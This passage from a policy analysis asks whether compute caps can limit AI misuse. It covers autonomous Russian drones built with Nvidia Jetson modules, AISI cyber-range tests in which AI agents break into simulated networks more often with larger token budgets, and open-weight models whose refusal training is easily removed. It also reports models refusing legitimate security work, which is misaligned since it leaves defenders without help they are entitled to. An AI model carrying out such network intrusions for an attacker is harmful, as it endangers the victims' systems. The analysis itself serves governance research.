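Public evidence about drones' onboard chips comes mostly from wreckage in Ukraine. Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robotics, in a Russian drone called the V2U. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the computer's price at $249 and reports that it lets the drone operate without human intervention. TechSpot's *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* describes another Russian drone that carries a Jetson Orin, rated at 67 trillion operations a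 second, and a radio modem for communicating with other drones.

A thousand of these modules would cost about $250,000 and together perform 67,000 trillion operations a second, about the same as 68 of the data-centre chips that Sastry and colleagues used to price GPT-4's training. This comparison overstates the swarm's compute, because the module's rating counts simpler arithmetic. A regulator looking for unusually large users would have no reason to notice 68 chips in one building, let alone the equivalent spread across a thousand aircraft.

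The other meters would not help much either. A drone that runs its own model does not send requests to a model provider or rent time from a cloud company. Somebody has to train the model beforehand, perhaps in a data centre, but an object-recognition model can be small enough that its training looks like ordinary commercial work. The remaining option, a meter in the drone's chip, would have to cover a product that students and hobbyists buy, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls.

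Governments can still restrict who buys the modules. Puri's reasoning has some force here, because a manufacturer can copy software for free but needs another module for every drone. However, it is difficult to keep a cheap, widely sold product away from one country.

### What export controls have done

Nvidia closed its Russian offices and ended direct sales there in 2022, but its modules have continued to arrive. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported a Jetson module among 35 electronic components identified in a new Russian cruise missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). Nvidia released that version a year after leaving Russia, as OODA Loop's *Ukraine Says Nvidia Jetson Gear Found in Russian S-71M Missile* points out, so a third party must have supplied it. Nvidia said that many resellers offer used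 Jetsons and that it cannot track its products after sale.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* explains that American controls focus on powerful data-centre chips and do not usually cover the low-power modules sold to startups, laboratories and hobbyists. A buyer outside Russia can therefore easily get one and pass it on. Markings on the module in the missile indicate that it was packaged as recently as October 2025, more than three years after Nvidia left Russia. Stricter controls on Nvidia might push Russia towards Chinese substitutes, since Chinese companies already make most of the V2U's hardware.

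More ordinary parts also get through. Oshuev and Berdnyk (2026) report in *Ukraine war* that hundreds of thousands of German components have turned up in Russian drones despite sanctions. According to Fortune (2026), export controls have stopped some shipments. They probably also make parts slower and more expensive to obtain. But wreckage contains only the parts that arrived, so it cannot show how many more drones Russia would have built without the controls.

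A Russian drone running an autonomous AI system killed three Ukrainians in July 2026, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The drone used an Nvidia minicomputer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers.

Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in drawing attention to Western parts, and not every identification is firm. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip in one recovered drone. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports a Jetson in a third model, the Lancet-3, so the general pattern is well supported.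 The evidence about swarms is much weaker, because these reports mostly concern individual drones, and a radio modem does not prove that large groups can coordinate.

A cap on data-centre compute would not restrict any drone that runs its model on board. A limit on small computing modules could restrict Russian manufacturers, but only if resellers in many countries enforced it, and the continued supply to those manufacturers since 2022 suggests that resellers would not.

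## Network intrusions that succeed more often with a larger token budget

A compute cap would shrink a fraud or surveillance operation mainly by reducing the number of targets it reaches. In a network intrusion, extra compute also improves a model's chance of success against a single target.

Models succeed at network intrusions more often with a larger token budget because they work as agents, repeatedly running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Each round uses tokens, so a small budget ends the attempt early, while a large one lets the model explore and recover from mistakes.

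The best measurements of this effect come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks and defences.

### How success rises with tokens

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes AISI's tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The researchers varied the token budget and counted the steps each model completed.

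Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the model.

The 59% seems to be a relative increase. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens. A 59% increase would bring that to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives for the same model on the larger budget. The model therefore completed about six more steps with ten times the compute.

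Better models made a bigger difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, so 18 months of progress added about eight steps. At that pace, cutting an attacker's tokens by 90% would set the attacker back roughly a year. This estimate is rough because some steps are much harder than others.

A weak model may also stop improving early as its token budget grows. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests, reports that GPT-4o levelled off far below 10 million tokens. The finding that performance does not plateau therefore applies to newer models.

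No model in the seven-model study finished either range. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the company network, which AISI calls The Last Ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that range, in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. Its performance was still rising when it reached the token limit. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours, although the earlier study put it at 14 hours for an expert.

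Progress since then has been quick. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that by July 2026, four publicly available closed models had finished The Last Ones, and one open-weight model had done so once.

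Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network because the model starts with network access, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems.

AISI found the same pattern on shorter tasks in a study with Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models. Each organisation tested models on some of its private tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 rounds of action at Irregular. A tool condensed each model's earlier work so that the model could continue after its memory filled up. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than normal. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose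 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

These attempts were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost AISI around $10, and none cost more than $60. Most of Irregular's hard challenges cost up to $20 a run, though a few approached $100.

AISI notes that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. The gains from larger token budgets may also be specific to security work. Results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, suggest that some software engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way.

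### What a budget cut costs an attacker

To show why testers need large budgets, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The figures are illustrative, but they help in working out what a token cap would do.

Going from 2 million to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings. If every doubling adds the same amount, each is worth 25 ÷ 4.6, or about 5.4 percentage points:

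chance of success = 5% + 5.4 points × number of doublings above 2 million tokens

Halving the budget for one target from 50 million to 25 million tokens therefore reduces the chance of success from 30% to about 25%. Even a 90% cut, to 5 million tokens, leaves a 12% chance.

Suppose an attacker has a budget of 5 billion tokens, enough to use 50 million on each of 100 targets. After a cut to that budget, the attacker can either use fewer tokens on each of the 100 targets or keep using 50 million per target and attack fewer of them.

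| Total budget | Successes if the attacker keeps 100 targets | Successes if the attacker keeps 50 million tokens per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 30 | 30 |
| 2.5 billion | 25 | 15 |
| 500 million | 12 | 3 |

A sensible attacker whose total token budget was cut would keep the same targets and spend fewer tokens on each. Halving the budget would then prevent about a sixth of the intrusions, and cutting it by 90% would prevent only 60%.

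A cap limits indiscriminate criminals with an endless supply of targets more than it limits a spy with a short list. On the same figures, such a criminal gets the most successes by spending about 3 million tokens on each target, with an 8% chance of success. The 5 billion tokens would cover nearly 1,700 targets and produce about 135 successes. The criminal is already spending the most efficient amount per target, so halving the budget halves the number of successes.

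Each extra 5.4 points in the success rate requires twice as many tokens, but because the cost starts at $10, its exponential growth does not protect a victim much. If the trend continued, reaching 50% would take about 650 million tokens, or roughly $130 at AISI's average cost per token.

All of this assumes that the 30% chance applies equally to every target. If attempts are independent, 25 short ones with 2 million tokens each would give a 72% chance of at least one success, more than twice the chance from one long attempt with the same 50 million tokens. But if the model always breaks into the weakest 30% of networks and never into the others, trying the same network again achieves nothing. The truth is probably in between, so a provider that limited only the length of each attempt would risk achieving very little, because an attacker could start another.

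AISI's testing shows how quickly a fixed token limit can lose its effect. To compare models over time, AISI limits them to 2.5 million tokens on a standard set of tasks, six of which it estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time within the limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the limit.

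### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was weakly defended, so a harder network might still have required enormous amounts of compute. AISI tested this with a new range called Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but no one planted one in Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

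AISI tested three OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Typical time | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) had estimated the cost of a single attempt by Mythos Preview at the easier company network at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. That estimate was probably too high, because much of what an agent processes is text it has already read, and providers usually charge less for that. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI later put the cost of a run of the same length at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and far less with one open-weight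 model.

The Zero Energy results also suggest that success rises with tokens only within a certain range. GPT-5.6 Sol was too weak to succeed with the budget it had, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, so a larger budget could not have raised its success rate. A cap can change the outcome only if it sets the budget below what the model needs, and that amount is falling. A limit of $200 per intrusion would have stopped a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra, but not one by its successor.

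$50 rents one data-centre chip for about nine hours at the price Sastry and colleagues assumed, $5.60 an hour. A cap low enough to prevent the fastest intrusion would also prevent a student from renting a single chip overnight. The traffic would not look unusual either. Even within the rate limit Anthropic set for its lowest tier of customers in May 2026, a user could send 100 million tokens in less than two and a half days.

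The result does not prove that the model can break into any company for $50. AISI tested a pre-release version with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The range had no active defenders, and a misconfiguration gave the models a foothold that the range's builders had not intended.

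The last of these caveats carries less weight because real networks contain mistakes too. When AISI tested several models on a copy of its own research platform, the models found a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Finding it required combining five separate steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the discovery cost less than £150 in tokens.

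The lack of defenders matters more, because Zero Energy does not show how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against people trying to stop it. During the same exercise, a basic commercial alarm system did not report any of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. In a real attack, security staff might have used such a warning to shut the intruder out.

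Tests on real products suggest that AI models still cannot breach some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges that use current software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successful runs would also cost substantially less than Sol's if both models had the same price per token. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular did not see a successful attack on a fully hardened target.

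### Limiting the number of intrusions

A cap that cannot stop one intrusion might still limit how many an attacker attempts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 intrusions into networks like Zero Energy, and a 90% cut would leave enough for about 600. Puri's argument about scale holds here because the model succeeds almost every time and each new target needs its own tokens.

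The price of compute also affects which victims are worth attacking. A criminal who expects to make $1,000 from a small business would not spend $12,500 to break in, but might well spend $168. A cap that made compute scarce enough to raise its price could again make some of these businesses unprofitable to attack.

There is some evidence that attackers are already moving towards smaller targets. The security firm zkSecurity writes that attacks on smaller projects are increasing exponentially, and attributes this to the falling cost of finding and exploiting bugs. This is the opinion of a firm that sells security services, and it covers only one part of the industry, but it fits the expectation that cheaper attacks make smaller targets profitable.

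As with fraud, the attacker may run short of something other than compute first. A ransomware gang with access to 6,000 networks would still have to steal the data, negotiate with the victims and launder the payments. If it could handle only 100 victims a year, it would need less than $17,000 of compute, so cutting a $1 million compute budget by 90% would not reduce the number of victims. A spy agency that only copied data from each network would have fewer bottlenecks, so a cap could limit it more if it did not have its own chips.

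### Whether defenders must outspend attackers

A cap would also apply to network defenders unless the rules exempted them. Whether this matters depends on how much compute defence requires.

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the American think tank CNAS, Withers (2025) argues that expensive inference could favour attackers. Most automated security tools have cost almost nothing to run, so a company could use them everywhere. But with the best AI tools, checking twice as many systems takes about twice as much compute. Defenders have to cover their whole attack surface, while an attacker can choose a small part of it. If a thorough search cost $168 per system, a company with 1,000 systems would have to spend $168,000 to check them all, but an attacker could pick ten and spend $1,680.

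Withers presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast. The report says that AI has helped defenders on balance so far, because it can watch large networks continuously and react as fast as an automated attack. Defenders can also share information, which attackers often cannot do because they must work in secret. The defenders' disadvantage would grow only if the best tools kept improving with more spending, and it would matter most against well-funded attackers. When the report came out, an AI that could carry out a whole attack alone was still speculative. Results from the ranges have since removed much of that doubt, but they also show that attackers may not need much money.

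Breunig concluded from the results on The Last Ones that if a model keeps finding weaknesses for as long as somebody pays for tokens, defenders must spend more tokens finding them than attackers will spend exploiting them. Breunig compares this to "proof of work", the system that some cryptocurrencies use to reward whoever does the most computation. On this view, cheaper tokens do not help defenders, because attackers can also buy more of them. How much a defender must spend depends on how much a successful attack is worth.

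The programmer who writes as antirez thinks the proof-of-work analogy is wrong. In proof of work, enough computation is guaranteed to find an answer. But a program contains a limited number of meaningful paths, so a model's repeated searches start to cover the same ground. After that, progress depends on the model's intelligence rather than the number of attempts.

The evidence partly supports both writers. More tokens clearly helped recent models on AISI's ranges, which is consistent with Breunig's argument. But GPT-4o levelled off early, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy where a better model never failed, which fits antirez's account. The two writers are partly describing different stages, since extra compute helps until the model has found everything it can.

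Withers thinks complex software has an effectively inexhaustible supply of vulnerabilities, at least as it is currently written, which would mean defenders could never finish fixing them. Evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests otherwise. Its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview then found only one minor vulnerability, along with four false alarms. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and most companies run software that has been checked far less.

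Defenders can also share the cost of finding flaws, which the proof-of-work comparison leaves out. Once the developers of a shared program fix a flaw, everybody who installs the new version benefits. Willison (2026) highlights this part of Breunig's argument, which implies that open-source software becomes more valuable when security depends on spending tokens. If 1,000 companies use the same library, $10,000 spent on checking it comes to $10 each. Breunig adds that attackers will also spend more on popular libraries, because a single flaw exposes many targets. Each company still has to search its own settings for mistakes, such as the one AISI found in its cloud.

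### Comparing attack and defence at the same price

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared the value of extra spending on attack and on defence. The attack tasks were 39 challenges from hacking competitions. The defence tasks were 31 questions from a public exercise in which the player investigates two intrusions by searching a company's records. Most runs had a limit of $2.10 per question. The researchers then rescored the finished runs, counting any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures.

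This shows how much of each model's score depended on the extra money:

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 limit → full budget | Defence score, $0.80 limit → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% → 74% | 91% → 94% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% → 94% | 74% → 81% |

For the first two models, extra money helped with attack much more than with defence. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit on the defence questions to $4.20 raised its score by less than one point. Kassianik and colleagues explain that an attacking model can use the money to recover from false starts, whereas a defending model often spends it on more searches after missing the important record.

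GPT-5.5 does not fit this account, since it gained more on defence. It had already solved nearly all the attack challenges for less than $0.80, so it had little left to gain on them. The flat defence scores may also partly reflect memorised answers, which extra spending cannot improve much. The exercise is old and public, and both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored at least half the points without looking at any records, probably because some of the answers were in their training data.

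The defence questions also cover only the investigation of an intrusion that has already happened. Preventing an intrusion means looking for weaknesses before the attacker finds them, which is much the same work as attacking. If extra tokens help a model break in, they should also help a defender who uses it to test the network. A compute cap could therefore seriously hinder prevention, though it would probably have little effect on investigations.

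### What a general cap would do to defenders

A simple example shows when that harm would outweigh the benefit. Suppose 100 companies each have one network, and without a cap each company has enough compute for a thorough check. An attacker has enough compute to try each network once and always gets into an unchecked one. A cap then cuts both sides' compute by 90%, so only ten networks get a check and the attacker can try only ten, chosen at random. The table shows the expected number of intrusions, depending on how many attacks a check prevents.

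| | Check prevents 50% | Check prevents 90% | Check prevents 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Cap on everyone | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Cap that the attacker avoids | 95 | 91 | 90 |

A cap on everyone prevents most of the intrusions if checks are mediocre, but increases them if checks are excellent, because companies then lose more protection than the attacker loses in reach. With these numbers, the cap starts to increase intrusions when a check prevents about 91% of attacks. If the attacker avoids the cap, for instance by running an open-weight model at home, the cap increases intrusions however good the checks are.

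Some defenders are limited more by staff time than by compute. AISI's two-week search of its own platform used less than £1,000 in tokens, but experienced engineers had to work out which of the models' many warnings were serious, and their time was scarce. A moderate token cap would not have stopped that project, and an organisation that already has more warnings than it can investigate would gain little from extra tokens.

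The largest defensive projects are more exposed to a cap. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in credits, to find flaws in important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The better model may account for part of this increase, but Epoch AI thinks a sharp rise in spending could also explain it. If so, a cap would have left some of those flaws for attackers to find.

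A government could exempt defenders, but someone would have to decide who counts as one. Some model providers already make such decisions. Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol at first refused 106 of 117 attempts at the attack challenges and scored 9%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the model scored 87%. The researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two tests, but the difference is far larger than any they found from extra spending.

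Refusals also hinder defenders. Claude Fable 5 refused all the attack challenges, which a company might reasonably want to use to train its staff, and five of 93 attempts at the defence questions. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, that restrictions on leading models are already slowing down security teams as they respond to attacks. Verification can reduce this problem, but a team needs to have completed it before discovering an intruder.

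## Open-weight models and the falling cost of the same capability

OpenAI could refuse Kassianik and colleagues at first and admit them later because GPT-5.6 Sol runs only where OpenAI allows it. A developer that publishes a model's files gives up this control. Anyone can copy the files and run the model on other hardware, without an account that the developer could meter, limit or close.

The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, screen their requests, ban them or withdraw the model from circulation, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Before publishing the model, the developer can still train it to refuse harmful requests, but people with the files can often reverse that training easily.

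### What is left to count

After a model's weights are published, a regulator can still meter the hardware that runs it. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai therefore had no tokens to count, but whoever supplied the servers could have recorded the chip-hours.

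CAISI used some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips, and GLM-5.2 is probably much too large for the desktop computers in Puri's simulations. An attacker would therefore probably rent chips, which would let a cloud company check who the customer is. But compression reduces the hardware needed. CAISI ran a version that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which roughly halves the memory it needs, and still reproduced the developer's scores on two tests.

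The cloud company's records would also be hard to interpret. If a model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, an attack that takes 100 million tokens needs roughly 6 × 10^18 FLOP. On the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4, one chip could do that in under six hours. A large model needs several chips to hold its weights, but the company would still bill for only a few chip-hours, as much as a small company might use to try out a chatbot.

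Some attackers will prefer to buy access from a company that hosts open models, and that company can count tokens and close accounts just as OpenAI can. But a customer who loses an account there can keep using the same model through another host or on rented chips, whereas somebody banned from ChatGPT has to find a different model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Losing the provider's controls matters less if open models are too weak to be dangerous. So far they have trailed the best closed models. AISI measures the gap by finding a closed model with results similar to an open model's and comparing their release dates.

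In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was released five months after Opus 4.5 and matched it on the short tasks but did worse on the ranges. AISI put the overall gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

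Using different tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which makes the estimate more credible. The estimate is still rough because AISI had only a few ranges. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved sharply on earlier models in April 2026. It was unclear whether open models could keep up, and the first evidence suggested that they might not. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the range The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the range once in ten attempts.

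Kimi K3 was further behind at turning known software flaws into working attacks. The test used 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%. The American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

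The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. If this speculative explanation is right, a provider that refuses dangerous requests also slows down anyone copying its model.

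Any such delay did not last long. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its files in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with an Anthropic model from June, which represented the closed frontier at that time. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results:

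| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small network with standard protections | Finished 3 of 10; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: the model starts outside the network | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that a model with three successes is better than one with two, so the results support only the claim that the models are comparable. The ranges again had no active defenders.

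Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, about the same gap as in July. But the open models that arrive after that gap have become much more capable. In June, the best open model typically got a third of the way through a weakly defended network. By November, anyone could download one that sometimes took over a network with antivirus software on every machine.

Moonshot had tried to prevent this. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the files. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much difference this made without results for the same model trained on all the data. AISI did not test how well the model turns known flaws into attacks, where the missing data might matter more. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks,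 so an attacker would not have needed to remove its safeguards.

In June, the American government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Five months later, foreigners had an equivalent model, as far as these ranges can measure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open models will probably match the best closed models of December 2026. Those include GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed Zero Energy on every attempt.

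### What a $10,000 ceiling allows

Open models are often cheaper to run as well, so a fixed limit on spending allows more attempts. Suppose a government could somehow hold an attacker to $10,000 of AI use. This table shows how many runs of 100 million tokens that would buy at the prices AISI published in July:

| Model | Price per run | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 118 |
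| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 8,400 |

The same ceiling allows seventy times as many runs. That figure exaggerates the problem because DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable than Opus 4.6. Its runs typically ended earlier in the attack, and thousands of failed intrusions may do less harm than a hundred that get further.

AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which removes most of this difference. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. On those tasks, switching from the closed to the open model would let an attacker do about 2.5 times as much with the same money in the first pair and about 45 times as much in the second. The comparison leaves out harder tasks, where a cheaper model might need many attempts or never succeed.

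Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, $10,000 would pay for around 240 attempts on networks like Doing Life, of which about 70 would succeed. Failed runs may well cost more, since Faisal reports that the model could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt.

Prices also don't measure compute, because a provider may charge far more than its costs, or less to win customers. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore probably doesn't use 71 times less compute than Opus. AISI warns that the real compute costs of the open models may differ from its figures because it used the developers' advertised prices but ran the models elsewhere.

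If a government set the ceiling in FLOP instead of dollars, price cuts would no longer weaken it, but more efficient models still would.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate what it cost to run AI models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

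The study used open models to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Many companies can host the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the study found that better algorithms alone cut the cost of the same capability by a factor of about three a year.

If the same rates applied to hacking, a ceiling that allows 100 attacks today would soon allow many more:

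| Ceiling | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in dollars | 100 | 500 to 1,000 | 2,500 to 10,000 |
| Fixed in FLOP | 100 | 300 | 900 |

None of the tests measured hacking, so these figures are only a guide. On the science test, the price fell much faster for the highest-scoring models, by a factor of 31 a year, than for the lowest-scoring ones, by a factor of 1.7. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the best models, so the price of those abilities may fall faster than the average suggests.

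Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of using the best models, by contrast, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. A compute ceiling could therefore restrict the newest capabilities while becoming less and less effective at restricting those from the previous year.

### Who gets a capability, and when

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why both things happen at once. In its model of training, the amount of compute that money buys depends on hardware, and the performance that compute produces depends on algorithms. An improvement in either rate has two effects.

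The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model. A company with a billion dollars to spend benefits from cheaper training as much as a university does, and can use the savings to move further ahead.

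Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with large developers, mid-sized companies and individuals, each spending an amount that stays constant over time. The large developers discover a dangerous capability first. Mid-sized companies can reproduce it some time later, and individuals eventually can too, but by then the large developers have more advanced capabilities.

How long this takes depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by combining results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed this relationship:

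capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained in several sizes with the same methods. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or roughly six.

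This estimate is very uncertain. The annual factor could be from 1 to 50, depending on which family of models Ho and colleagues used. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier study that put the factor between 2 and 6. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3.

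The next table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today:

| Annual improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After one year at the sixfold rate, the capability would take less compute to train than GPT-4 did. At the price Sastry and colleagues assumed, training it would cost about $520 million today and $2.4 million in three years, even if chips got no cheaper. To keep covering this capability, a government would have to lower its training threshold to less than half a percent of its original value over those three years. The rules would then cover many more developers, most of them with harmless models.

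*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start. It adds that the problem could worsen if AI automates some of the research that makes algorithms more efficient.

### Why publication is faster than efficiency

If attackers had to train their own models, these rates would delay them by several years. At sixfold a year, an attacker with a thousandth of a leading developer's compute would need almost four years to reach the same capability, and at threefold a year, more than six.

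But that calculation assumes, as the basic model does, that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a developer publishes a model's files, because the capability then spreads fully and irreversibly. An attacker with very little compute only has to wait until a well-funded developer catches up and publishes its model.

If the compute needed to train a given capability falls sixfold a year, it halves in about five months. A company with half the leader's compute could therefore follow about five months behind, which is close to the gap that AISI measured. Companies that train on the answers of a rival's model might need even less compute.

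The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what a limit on developers could achieve. If a government cut a follower's training compute in half, the follower would have to wait for algorithms to become twice as efficient:

delay in years = log(size of the cut) ÷ log(annual improvement)

| Cut in the follower's compute | Delay at threefold a year | Delay at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 5 months |
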